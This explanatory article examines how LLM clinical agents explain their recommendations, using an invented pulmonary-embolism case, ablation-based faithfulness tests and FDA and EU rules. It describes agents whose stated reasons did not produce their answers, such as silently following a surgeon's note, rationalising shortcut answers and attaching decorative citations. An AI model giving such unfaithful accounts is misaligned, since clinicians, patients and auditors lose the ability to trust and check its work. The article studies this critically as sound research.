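# Explainability of LLM agents in clinical decision support

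## What a clinical agent does and what it offers as an explanation

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis, test or treatment for a particular patient. The oldest systems apply rules that experts wrote, such as one that triggers an alert when two prescriptions interact. Later systems use statistics or machine learning to calculate a risk from the patient's data. The newest use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. A clinical agent is an LLM system that chooses one step after another (questions, record look-ups, tests, searches) before it recommends a diagnosis or treatment. According to a short review by Ardic (2026), such agents differ from earlier decision support in that they plan towards a goal, use tools, and adjust later actions to intermediate results.

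Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a prominent example. According to a Romanian news report, *Microsoft prezintă un sistem AI pentru diagnostic medical* (2026), the journal Science published a study of it on 22 October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult textbooks and online resources. The whole comparison was simulated, a limitation that International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) also reports. Across the field, Ardic finds mostly technical validation and proofs of concept, and few prospective studies in routine care.

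Clinical agents usually give reasons for their recommendations. Clinicians, buyers, auditors and, where the law requires an explanation, regulators may want to know whether those reasons support the recommendation and whether they accurately describe what produced it. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

### A risk score, a single answer and a work-up

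A patient who becomes breathless a few days after an operation may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to an artery of the lung. Doctors often estimate how likely this is with the Wells score, which adds fixed points for seven items, including 1.5 for surgery in the previous four weeks and 1.5 for a heart rate above 100. The score hardly needs explaining, since anyone can redo the sum and see what each item contributed. A machine-learned risk score is harder to break down into contributions from each item, but it also turns one fixed set of inputs into one number.

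An LLM answers a single question by generating text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. This procedure produces both the recommendation and the reasons given for it, so a fluent reason is not by itself evidence of how the recommendation arose. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Explainability of Large Language Models* about models that write out their reasoning step by step, where it remains unclear whether the output is faithful to the reasoning shown to users.

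One convenience of a single answer is that the question contains everything about the patient that could have influenced it. An agent starts with a sentence or two and has to request the rest. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced MAI-DxO in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, where an agent can ask about history or examination, order a test, or commit once to a diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and releases a finding only when the agent explicitly requests it. They argue that evaluations that provide the full case upfront can hide premature closure, indiscriminate test ordering and anchoring on an early hypothesis.

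The diagnosis and the steps leading to it can also differ in quality. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several models work through cases turn by turn. On one of their two test sets, the strongest model, GPT-5.4, reached the right diagnosis in 81% of cases, but its choice of tests scored only 0.47 for precision and 0.56 for recall. About half the tests it ordered were not on the reference list, and it missed slightly less than half of the tests on that list. Reasons for the final diagnosis would leave most of these choices unexplained. *From Features to Actions* (2026), which compares explanation methods for traditional and agentic systems, concludes more generally that explanations of agents must account for sequences of actions and tool calls as well as the final text.

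### The loop, on an invented case

The following case is invented. A 64-year-old woman had a knee replacement five days ago and has been breathless since this morning. The ward doctor asks a clinical agent to assess her and recommend the next step.

Ordinary software around the model keeps the loop going. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, built to test agents on 100 tasks adapted from real specialist consultations. At each turn, the software sends the model the task and the complete history so far. The model may write some reasoning, and it makes one or more tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format, such as a search of the patient's laboratory results. The software carries out the calls, adds the results to the history and repeats the process until the model gives a final response or reaches a step limit. The agent sees only the parts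 of the record that its queries return. Tasks took an average of 27 tool calls.

In the invented case, the agent first requests vital signs and recent notes. It gets a heart rate of 112, an oxygen saturation of 91% and no fever. The notes include one line that the on-call surgeon wrote an hour earlier, "possible embolism, get a CT."

The agent then forms a ranked list of hypotheses, such as embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, which clinicians call a differential diagnosis. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of five doctors. One tracks the three most likely conditions with a probability for each, another picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Hsu and colleagues similarly ask the agent, at every turn, to write the ranked list, state the main remaining uncertainty, and then select a test that would resolve it.

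Our agent next chooses its tools. It requests the chest X-ray report, because pneumonia would probably show there, and searches a library of guidelines. In this example the choice fits the hypothesis. Hsu and colleagues found that LLMs often order tests with no clear connection to the hypotheses they have just written, and that they may keep a first diagnosis despite contrary results or switch between unrelated ones. The written hypothesis therefore may not explain the test that follows it.

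The agent reads that the X-ray is clear, which makes pneumonia less likely, and that a guideline recommends going straight to a CT scan when embolism is likely. It then fills in a Wells calculator and gets 6 points. A score above 4 means embolism is likely.

The agent also decides when to stop the work-up. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, studied this decision on 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain. Their agent's error rate was 28.3% when it used only the patient's history and 34.3% when it was forced to complete the full work-up. The agent's own score for when to stop barely separated its right diagnoses from its wrong ones (0.552, where 0.5 is chance), while a separately trained estimator reached 0.853. Wu and Rus call their results exploratory because they had already seen the evaluation labels during development. They also used a small model, so the finding may not carry over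 to larger agents. Still, the results give a reason to ask why an agent stopped where it did, which an explanation of its diagnosis does not answer.

Finally the agent recommends a CT pulmonary angiogram, a scan of the lung arteries with contrast dye.

Not all products on the market run such a loop. TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* describes a chatbot that combines patient records, literature-based answers and 22 clinical calculators. As described, the clinician asks the questions and calls up the calculators, steps that a clinical agent would take by itself.

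### Four things the agent could show the doctor

When the doctor asks why she should order the scan, the most familiar reply is stated reasoning, the system's written account of how it reached its answer. Here it might cite a recent knee replacement, a fast heart rate, and low oxygen with a clear chest X-ray as making embolism the most likely cause. The model may write this account before or after the answer, in full or as a summary, and its form can mislead. In MAI-DxO, the reasoning is presented as a debate among five doctors, but a single language model writes all five parts, so any agreement among them does not come from independent judges.

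The agent could also cite sources, in this case the guideline passage. It found the passage by retrieval, in which a search step fetches documents from an outside collection and adds them to the model's input before the model generates its answer. The doctor can open the guideline and check that it backs the advice, but reading it won't show her whether the passage influenced the advice. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes citation support, which means that the source backs the claim, from citation use, which means that the source influenced the claim. It also raises the possibility that a system attaches citations after the fact as decoration.

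An internal attribution explains a decision in terms of the model's own activations, features or weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes an input, so they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that go with some concept. In the invented case, they might report that a feature for recent surgery was strongly active and raised the probability of the CT recommendation. This work requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents its model over the internet will usually lack. Showing what was active is also not enough to explain a decision. *From Features to Actions* warns that attention scores, which govern how much each token draws on the others, are not a faithful explanation in general.

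The run log is the stored record of the agent's actions, tool calls and returned results, in order. It would show the doctor that the agent read the vital signs, the notes, the X-ray report and the guideline, and that it used the calculator. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, want an audit trail to also record which guidelines the agent consulted, how patient-specific factors influenced the recommendation, which alternatives it rejected and when human review began. Software can record the consulted guidelines and the start of human review directly because these are events, but the influence of patient-specific factors is not an event it can record this way. If a log has an entry for that influence, the model probably wrote it, which would make the entry stated reasoning, even though it is stored in the log.

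The same caution applies to items that look like hard data. Three of the 6 points on the Wells score depend on whether any other diagnosis is at least as likely as embolism, which the agent judged itself.

### Good reasons that did nothing

The log shows that the agent read the surgeon's one-line note, but its stated reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose an auditor deletes the note and runs the agent twenty times, and it nearly always recommends antibiotics and a repeat X-ray instead of the CT. The auditor then restores the note and deletes every mention of the knee operation, and the agent recommends the CT as before.

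The recommendation is still just as well justified. A justification consists of reasons that would support the recommendation, whether or not they produced it, and a recent operation, a fast heart rate and low oxygen with a clear X-ray are good reasons for the scan. A causal explanation identifies what produced the output. According to the auditor's results, the surgeon's line produced the recommendation and the operation did not. Conversely, "the surgeon's note asked for a CT" would be an accurate causal explanation but a weak justification.

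This matters even though the scan is the right one. The ward doctor may take the agent's answer as an independent second opinion, when the agent has only repeated the surgeon's opinion with better reasons. If the surgeon guesses wrong about the next patient, the agent would presumably follow that guess and give reasons for it too.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes such a system as a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator. The paper is about LLM accounts of why people decide as they do, but the problem and one of the proposed checks also apply to clinical agents. In this check, a model receives the patient's record and the finished recommendation, then writes reasons for the recommendation. If clinicians rate these reasons as highly as the agent's own reasoning, their ratings cannot be used to tell an explanation from a rationalisation.

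Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most of this literature uses their terms. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. A plausible explanation can still be unjustified, for example if it convinces a reader by quoting a guideline that does not exist. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

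Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would need no explanation of it, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without, although the highlights do not show which words mattered.

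The ban on human judgement seems slightly too strong for agents with a run log. If a clinician reads in the agent's explanation that "the echocardiogram was normal", but finds no echocardiogram in the log or in the material the agent started with, the explanation cannot be true as it stands. This check can show that an explanation is false, but not that it is true. In the embolism case, the explanation agrees with the log, but the surgeon's line could still have determined the agent's conclusion.

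In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared reasoning from an agentic system with reasoning from a non-agentic one, and judged the agent's reasoning trustworthy in 84.13% of cases. This is a substantial result about plausibility, but it does not show whether the reasoning is faithful. Accuracy does not establish faithfulness either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, across several models and 150 medical examination questions, correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. The study used single questions rather than agent runs, but its results are evidence against assuming that a correct answer was reached for the reasons the system gives.

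Explanations simplify, so none is faithful in every detail. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

### Three causal questions

The auditor in the invented case changed one thing and ran the agent again, rather than asking whether its reasoning sounded right. An ablation removes a single element (a finding, a source, a test result, an internal feature) to check whether the output changes. For text, Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasing the parts that the explanation marks as most relevant and expecting a different output, or erasing the least relevant parts and expecting the same one. An experimenter can intervene in a clinical agent in three places, and each intervention tests something different.

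1. Does the output depend on the finding named? Delete the knee operation from the record and see whether the agent still recommends the CT.
2. Does the output depend on the reasoning text? Leave the record alone, cut or alter the reasoning that precedes the recommendation, and let the model continue from there.
3. Does the output depend on the internal feature? Leave both record and text alone, suppress the feature while the model computes, and see whether the recommendation changes.

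The output in question may be the CT recommendation or an earlier choice, such as requesting an X-ray or deciding to stop. A guideline passage is part of the model's input, so an experimenter can delete it just as they can delete a finding. The question about reasoning text does not apply when an agent picks a step without writing any text.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose that in another version of the case, removing the operation from the record also removes the CT recommendation. The operation then matters to the output, but the model may have determined the recommendation while processing the record, before it wrote any reasoning. In that case, an experimenter can delete the whole reasoning paragraph and still get the CT recommendation. Conversely, suppose the model writes that the patient's D-dimer, a blood test for clot breakdown, is raised, although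 nobody has measured it. The model calculates its next tokens partly from that sentence, which can make a CT recommendation more likely. The output then depends on the reasoning text, even though the finding it cites does not exist.

Changing an internal feature can affect the recommendation differently from changing the patient record or the written reasoning. The feature thought to represent recent surgery may respond just as strongly to the words "orthopaedic ward". Suppressing it would then remove the CT recommendation, while deleting the operation from the record would not. Alternatively, deleting the operation may change the recommendation while suppressing the feature does not, because the model also carries the same information in other activations. A feature may also affect the recommendation without going through the written reasoning, so that rewriting the text has no effect.

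Deleting an item from the input may leave the agent's decision unchanged even if the item mattered. If the operation and the surgeon's note were each enough to prompt the CT, deleting only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The experimenter also has to delete them together. The usual methods for scoring parts of an input rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse.

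An agent's decisions also vary by chance. The best agent in Liu and colleagues' test completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on every one of three attempts. An agent that varies this much will sometimes drop the CT for reasons unrelated to the finding the experimenter removed. Comparing one run with the finding to one without it therefore proves very little. The experimenter has to run both versions many times and compare how often each ends in a CT.

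## Deciding what the explanation must make possible

Running an agent many times with and without a finding takes time and money, and some people who want an explanation do not need that kind of answer. The ward doctor in the invented case has a breathless patient and must decide whether to order the scan. She needs brief grounds that she can check against the patient and the record, including any findings that count against embolism and any results still missing. A justification is enough for this, but she also needs faithfulness if she counts the agent as a second opinion.

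Suppose the agent recommends antibiotics, the patient dies of an embolism, and the hospital appoints a reviewer to reconstruct the error. The reviewer needs the run log, the exact text the agent received at each step, and the versions of the model and the guideline library, in enough detail to rerun the case. If the vendor has since replaced the model, a rerun no longer tests the system that made the error. Persuasive reasons for the recommendation are useless to the reviewer and may mislead.

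A developer looks for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care. A developer needs explanations that are faithful across many cases, and can work with technical forms that ward doctors would not read.

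A patient may want to contest a decision, such as a hospital's refusal to give her a scan because her record wrongly lists an allergy to contrast dye. She needs to be told in plain language what part the agent had in the refusal and whether correcting the entry would change the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what small change in their data would have led to a different outcome. This kind of explanation requires no access to the model's internals, but it must be true of the system. If the agent would have advised against the scan even without the allergy entry, correcting her record will not help her get it.

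### Validated performance as the alternative

Some philosophers, lawyers and doctors think explanations of single decisions are the wrong thing to ask for. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. Theories about mechanisms have often turned out wrong, so he prefers evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in a defined use.

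Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, object more narrowly to explanations in which a second, simpler algorithm approximates the output of an opaque one. Since the second algorithm did not make the prediction, it does not provide a real understanding of it, and it may give quite different explanations for two nearly identical patients. They do not object to models simple enough to read directly. They want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where necessary.

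In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. A heat map on a chest X-ray can show where the model responded, but not what in that region mattered. Readers tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation rather than relying on such explanations, although they accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors examine a model as a whole.

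The asthma shortcut is a good reply to this argument. Validation on records from the same hospital would have made the shortcut look accurate, because the lower death rate was real there. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed it, but would have put patients at risk. Also, performance figures are averages over a group, while the doctor has to judge whether the system is wrong about a particular patient. Amann and colleagues (2020) add in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that leaving explainability out threatens core ethical values of medicine. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that there is usually no need to choose between readability and accuracy, because readable models often match opaque ones on structured data. That is a strong point about risk scores, but it helps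 little with agents, since nobody can yet build an LLM that is readable in this sense.

These arguments are about earlier models, and some apply to agents better than others. London's comparison with drugs works best for a fixed product. An aspirin tablet is the same every time, but an agent may take different steps on the same case, and its vendor can change the model or the instructions from month to month. Validation is still necessary, but it has to cover the variation in steps, and it goes out of date when the vendor makes changes.

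Babic and colleagues' objection applies to an account written after the answer, whether by the same model or another. Reasoning that the agent writes before its answer can influence that answer, which a heat map cannot do, but whether it did in a given case has to be tested. Stated reasoning also changes the gap that Ghassemi and colleagues describe, because the doctor can read that the chest X-ray was clear instead of guessing what a coloured patch means. But she may trust a fluent sentence more than a coloured patch, and the sentence can still misdescribe how the system reached its answer.

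On balance, the sceptics are right that an explanation should not excuse weak performance data, and right to doubt that it can safeguard an individual decision. Their case is much weaker against explanations meant for reviewers and developers. It also does not apply to the ordinary practice of giving a doctor grounds she can check for herself, which US law has made valuable to manufacturers.

### The American exemption

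The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some decision support from the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for an FDA webinar, list the four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

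1. The manufacturer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as the leads of an electrocardiogram.
2. The manufacturer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
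3. The manufacturer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The manufacturer intends it to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance consists of recommendations, except where it cites the law.

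Under the FDA's reading, whether an agent is a device depends heavily on the kind of data it analyses. The agent in the invented case read a radiologist's report of the chest X-ray, which is medical information. If it had analysed the image, it would have been a device. A single heart rate taken on the ward is also medical information, but repeated measurements can form a pattern, and the FDA classes software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a device. An agent that chooses its own record look-ups might request a series of readings halfway through a work-up, so a manufacturer that wants the exemption would presumably have to restrict the agent's tools.

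The agency uses "other medical information" to mean independently verified material, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. It still oversees software that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Part of what an LLM writes comes from its training, without a document to cite, so a developer may find this sourcing requirement hard to meet unless every medical claim rests on a retrieved text.

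The third criterion allows a list of options, ranked or not, but not a single specific output or directive. Under the January guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the guidance is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software that advises patients or their carers is still a device.

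A recommendation for an urgent CT would be unlikely to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which increases under urgency. Its examples of devices include a sepsis alarm and software that advises on transferring stroke patients. The embolism agent would almost certainly count as a device too, however good its reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without settling which decisions are time-critical. An agent that drafts a treatment plan for a patient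 with cognitive impairment has a better chance of exemption, since the doctor can spend an afternoon reviewing the plan.

### Reviewable grounds in the FDA's text

To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients. They should also list the medical information the software needs as input and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The output should give the health professional relevant facts about the patient and any known gaps in the data, such as missing or corrupted values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The agency warns against information overload and wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first. Developers may choose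 other approaches, provided the health professional can still review the basis for the software's recommendations.

Two of its examples describe software that passes. The first lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's data match their criteria, and flags expected data missing from the record. The second ranks cancer drugs by reported outcomes. It gives the basis of the ranking, provides full study reports, and identifies the studies that most closely matched the patient.

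A doctor could use all this material to judge whether the software's recommendation is sound, but none of the agency's recommendations requires a developer to show that the material produced the software's recommendation. To test how the basis is presented, the agency proposes only usability testing, which it considers necessary in some cases. Such tests can show that doctors understand the basis and can review it, but not that it faithfully reflects how the software reached its recommendation.

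Some of the FDA's wording does suggest that an explanation should give the actual causes of a recommendation. The clearest instance is in an example of software that fails the FDA's test, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA objects that the doctor has no information on the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Elsewhere it recommends making clear how the logic "was applied for the patient". Someone could fairly argue that an invented list of variables would not meet this standard, since the FDA asks for the variables that did influence the recommendation.

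That argument has limits. The agency bases its verdict on three faults together, because the mammogram software also fails to disclose its inputs adequately and to give details about its development and validation data. The agency does not say whether missing variables alone would have led to the same verdict. More importantly, it offers no method for establishing which variables had influence. Software that applies guideline rules needs no such method, because the rule that justifies the output also generates it. The guidance lists AI and machine learning among the approaches that a developer should summarise, but it does not cover systems that write their own reasons, and Covington's lawyers list AI among the subjects it does not address.

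In a slower version of the invented case, the agent recommends a treatment because a consultant's note suggests it, but cites only the guideline and the blood results. The guideline is real, the results are correct, and the list of inputs includes "clinical notes". The doctor can review all of this independently and may rightly agree, without learning that the note decided the answer. On its face, the fourth criterion requires grounds that the doctor can review, but does not test whether the explanation is faithful. A buyer who wants evidence of faithfulness has to require it in the contract, and can cite the mammogram example in support.

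### The discussion paper of August 2026

Products that do not qualify for the exemption are regulated as devices, and the FDA is still working out how to regulate those that use generative AI. It released a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. According to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper under five headings: risk, premarket evaluation, monitoring after release, files on foundation models, and agentic systems. Explanation comes up under several of these headings but does not have its own.

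The FDA proposes to judge risk by how severe the consequences of a wrong output could be and by what the software does, from giving information to acting with full autonomy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an output may count as directing action even if it avoids words like "recommend", and that a disclaimer may not change this. An agent's explanation could therefore raise its risk level, because detailed reasons that leave only one sensible option direct the doctor fairly firmly, even if they are offered "for consideration".

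The user's ability to judge the output also affects the risk. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether patients face greater risks than professionals because they may be less able to assess an output. The agency raises similar questions about generalists compared with specialists, and describes this concern as consistent with the independent-review criterion. If the FDA adopts this approach, whether an explanation can be reviewed will depend on the reader as well as the text. For example, a lung specialist may be able to check an explanation that a junior doctor on a night shift cannot.

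The paper treats limited transparency into the underlying model as a risk. Many manufacturers build on another company's model and know little about its training or updates. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information, including the model's architecture, its known failures and the availability of audit logs. Hall Render points out that FDA reviewers could use this information without the developer disclosing it to the public or to each manufacturer. The file might considerably improve the review of a product, but doctors and patients would learn nothing from it about a particular decision.

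The agency is considering a pre-release assessment modelled on how clinicians qualify. Manufacturers would first test the finished product on benchmarks for skills such as clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. Benchmarks for agents would also cover planning and carrying out multi-step tasks. Manufacturers would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for instance by running the system alongside real care without letting it affect patients. This is close to what London recommends. A score for communication quality would be useful, but if clinicians award it by reading the output, it will mostly measure whether the explanations are plausible.

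The FDA asks in its discussion paper whether agents need additional evaluation because they act in multiple steps, use outside tools and allow fewer opportunities for human review. It proposes no separate framework for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and it leaves open which generative functions count as devices. A manufacturer therefore cannot learn from the FDA's paper whether its agent needs clearance.

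Clinicians' groups and manufacturers have until 19 October 2026 to comment on the paper in docket FDA-2026-N-7874. Law firms and regulatory specialists have published several of the early reactions. Covington's lawyers complain that the paper does not set out how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially verification and validation under new names. She also finds no discussion of how manufacturers should write the design requirements that determine pass marks, a question she thinks should arguably come first. Her point applies to explanations too, because nobody can set a pass mark for one until the manufacturer has specified who will use it and what for.

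### European duties and American disclosure

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further than the American exemption by explicitly requiring explanation. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems. EU device law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act.

Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" give the provider considerable discretion.

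Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For a clinical agent, this arguably requires more than a list of reasons at the end, since a doctor can hardly intervene in a work-up she sees only once it is over. Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

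Article 86 gives individuals the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital that presents the agent's justification as its own reasoning has not explained the agent's role in the decision.

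The right covers only systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes triaging emergency patients and decisions by public authorities on eligibility for health care. An ordinary diagnostic agent is high-risk because it is a medical device, which comes under Annex I, so that classification does not bring it under Article 86. The patient with the wrong allergy entry might therefore have no claim under this article.

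The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the Annex III classification, so it will presumably have little practical effect before December 2027.

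The United States has a separate disclosure rule for software that handles health records. In 2024 the federal health-IT office, now called ASTP/ONC, added a criterion on decision support to its voluntary certification programme. Developers of certified record systems must let users see "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, input features, validation results, and the uses its developer cautions against. This information helps a buyer decide whether a tool suits the hospital's patients, but it cannot explain an individual recommendation because it is the same for every patient.

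In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a deregulatory package, HTI-5. The requirements stand unless a final rule removes them. Buyers should check the current text of the certification criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). Whether or not it still requires this information, they can ask vendors for it in the contract.

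## Testing whether the stated reasoning changed the answer

A hospital that asks for faithfulness in a contract also has to specify how the vendor should test it. The simplest test is to delete each finding the system gives as a reason, in turn, and run the system again, as the auditor in the invented case did with the surgeon's note. This works on any system that reads a case and returns an answer with reasons, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

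### Removing a finding and asking again

The procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model the full case, then record its answer and the findings it names as reasons.
2. Delete one of those findings from the case and leave everything else alone. With an agent, this includes deleting it from anything a tool might return.
3. Ask the same question again and record the new answer.
4. Restore the finding, delete the next one, and continue to the end of the list. Count the deletions that changed the answer.

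Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi turned this count into a Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. For a question q and a model m, let C be the set of concepts the model names, A(q) its answer to the full question, and A(q∖c) its answer once concept c is gone. Then

CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, so the score is the share of named concepts whose removal changes the answer. It ranges from 0 (no removal changes the answer) to 1 (every removal does).

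The worked example is a newborn girl with a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding great vessel, which is a heart defect. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to predict what further evaluation would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a condition caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22.

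The model named five concepts. Deleting the jaw and palate findings, which it had called "congenital dysmorphic features", didn't change the answer, nor did deleting the mother's substance use. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer to a "double bubble" sign, an X-ray appearance that suggests a blocked bowel. The paper also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal, so three of the five concepts are causal and the score is 0.60.

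Bolla and colleagues ran the test on six models and 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. On average, only 23.3% of the named concepts changed the answer when removed. The mean score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Scores also tended to be lower when a model answered more consistently across repeated runs (rank correlation of −0.466). They infer that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then supply plausible clinical reasons.

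Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only 8.8% of the concepts on their combined lists appeared on both. They therefore warn against treating agreement between models as corroboration. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% is weak evidence for it, because a single model's lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14%, depending on the model, when it answered the same question repeatedly. Lists from two different models thus overlap about as much as lists from the same model. The low overlap may be partly due to wording, if the comparison treats "tachycardia" and "fast heart rate" as different concepts.

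### Chance and redundancy

Neither "DiGeorge syndrome" nor "hypoparathyroidism" appears in the newborn case as printed. The model inferred both, so there was nothing to delete. The closest match is the answer option "Low PTH". If the experimenters deleted that option, the model could not choose it again, so its answer had to change. If they deleted nothing, the model's answer to an identical question changed by chance. Either way, the change does not show that the answer depended on the concept. Excluding these two concepts, the score is one out of three, or 0.33.

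The heart defect result is also uncertain. In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues had the same question reworded three times without changing its clinical content, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of the three versions. The model might therefore have changed its answer to the heart defect question after any edit.

The effect of chance depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. The paper gives a temperature of 0.7 and ten repeats for the runs that measured consistency, but it doesn't give the temperature or number of repeats for the ablation runs. The formula compares only two answers.

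If the ablation runs also used a temperature of 0.7, some answers would change by chance alone, which sets a minimum for the score. A model that gives its most common answer in 92% of runs will, when asked the same question twice, give different answers at least 8% of the time. The table compares each model's score with this minimum and with the rate at which rewording changed its answers. The last two columns are 100% minus the consistency and stability figures in the same paper.

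| Model | Answer changed after removing a named concept | Answer differs between identical runs, at least | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% | 51% |

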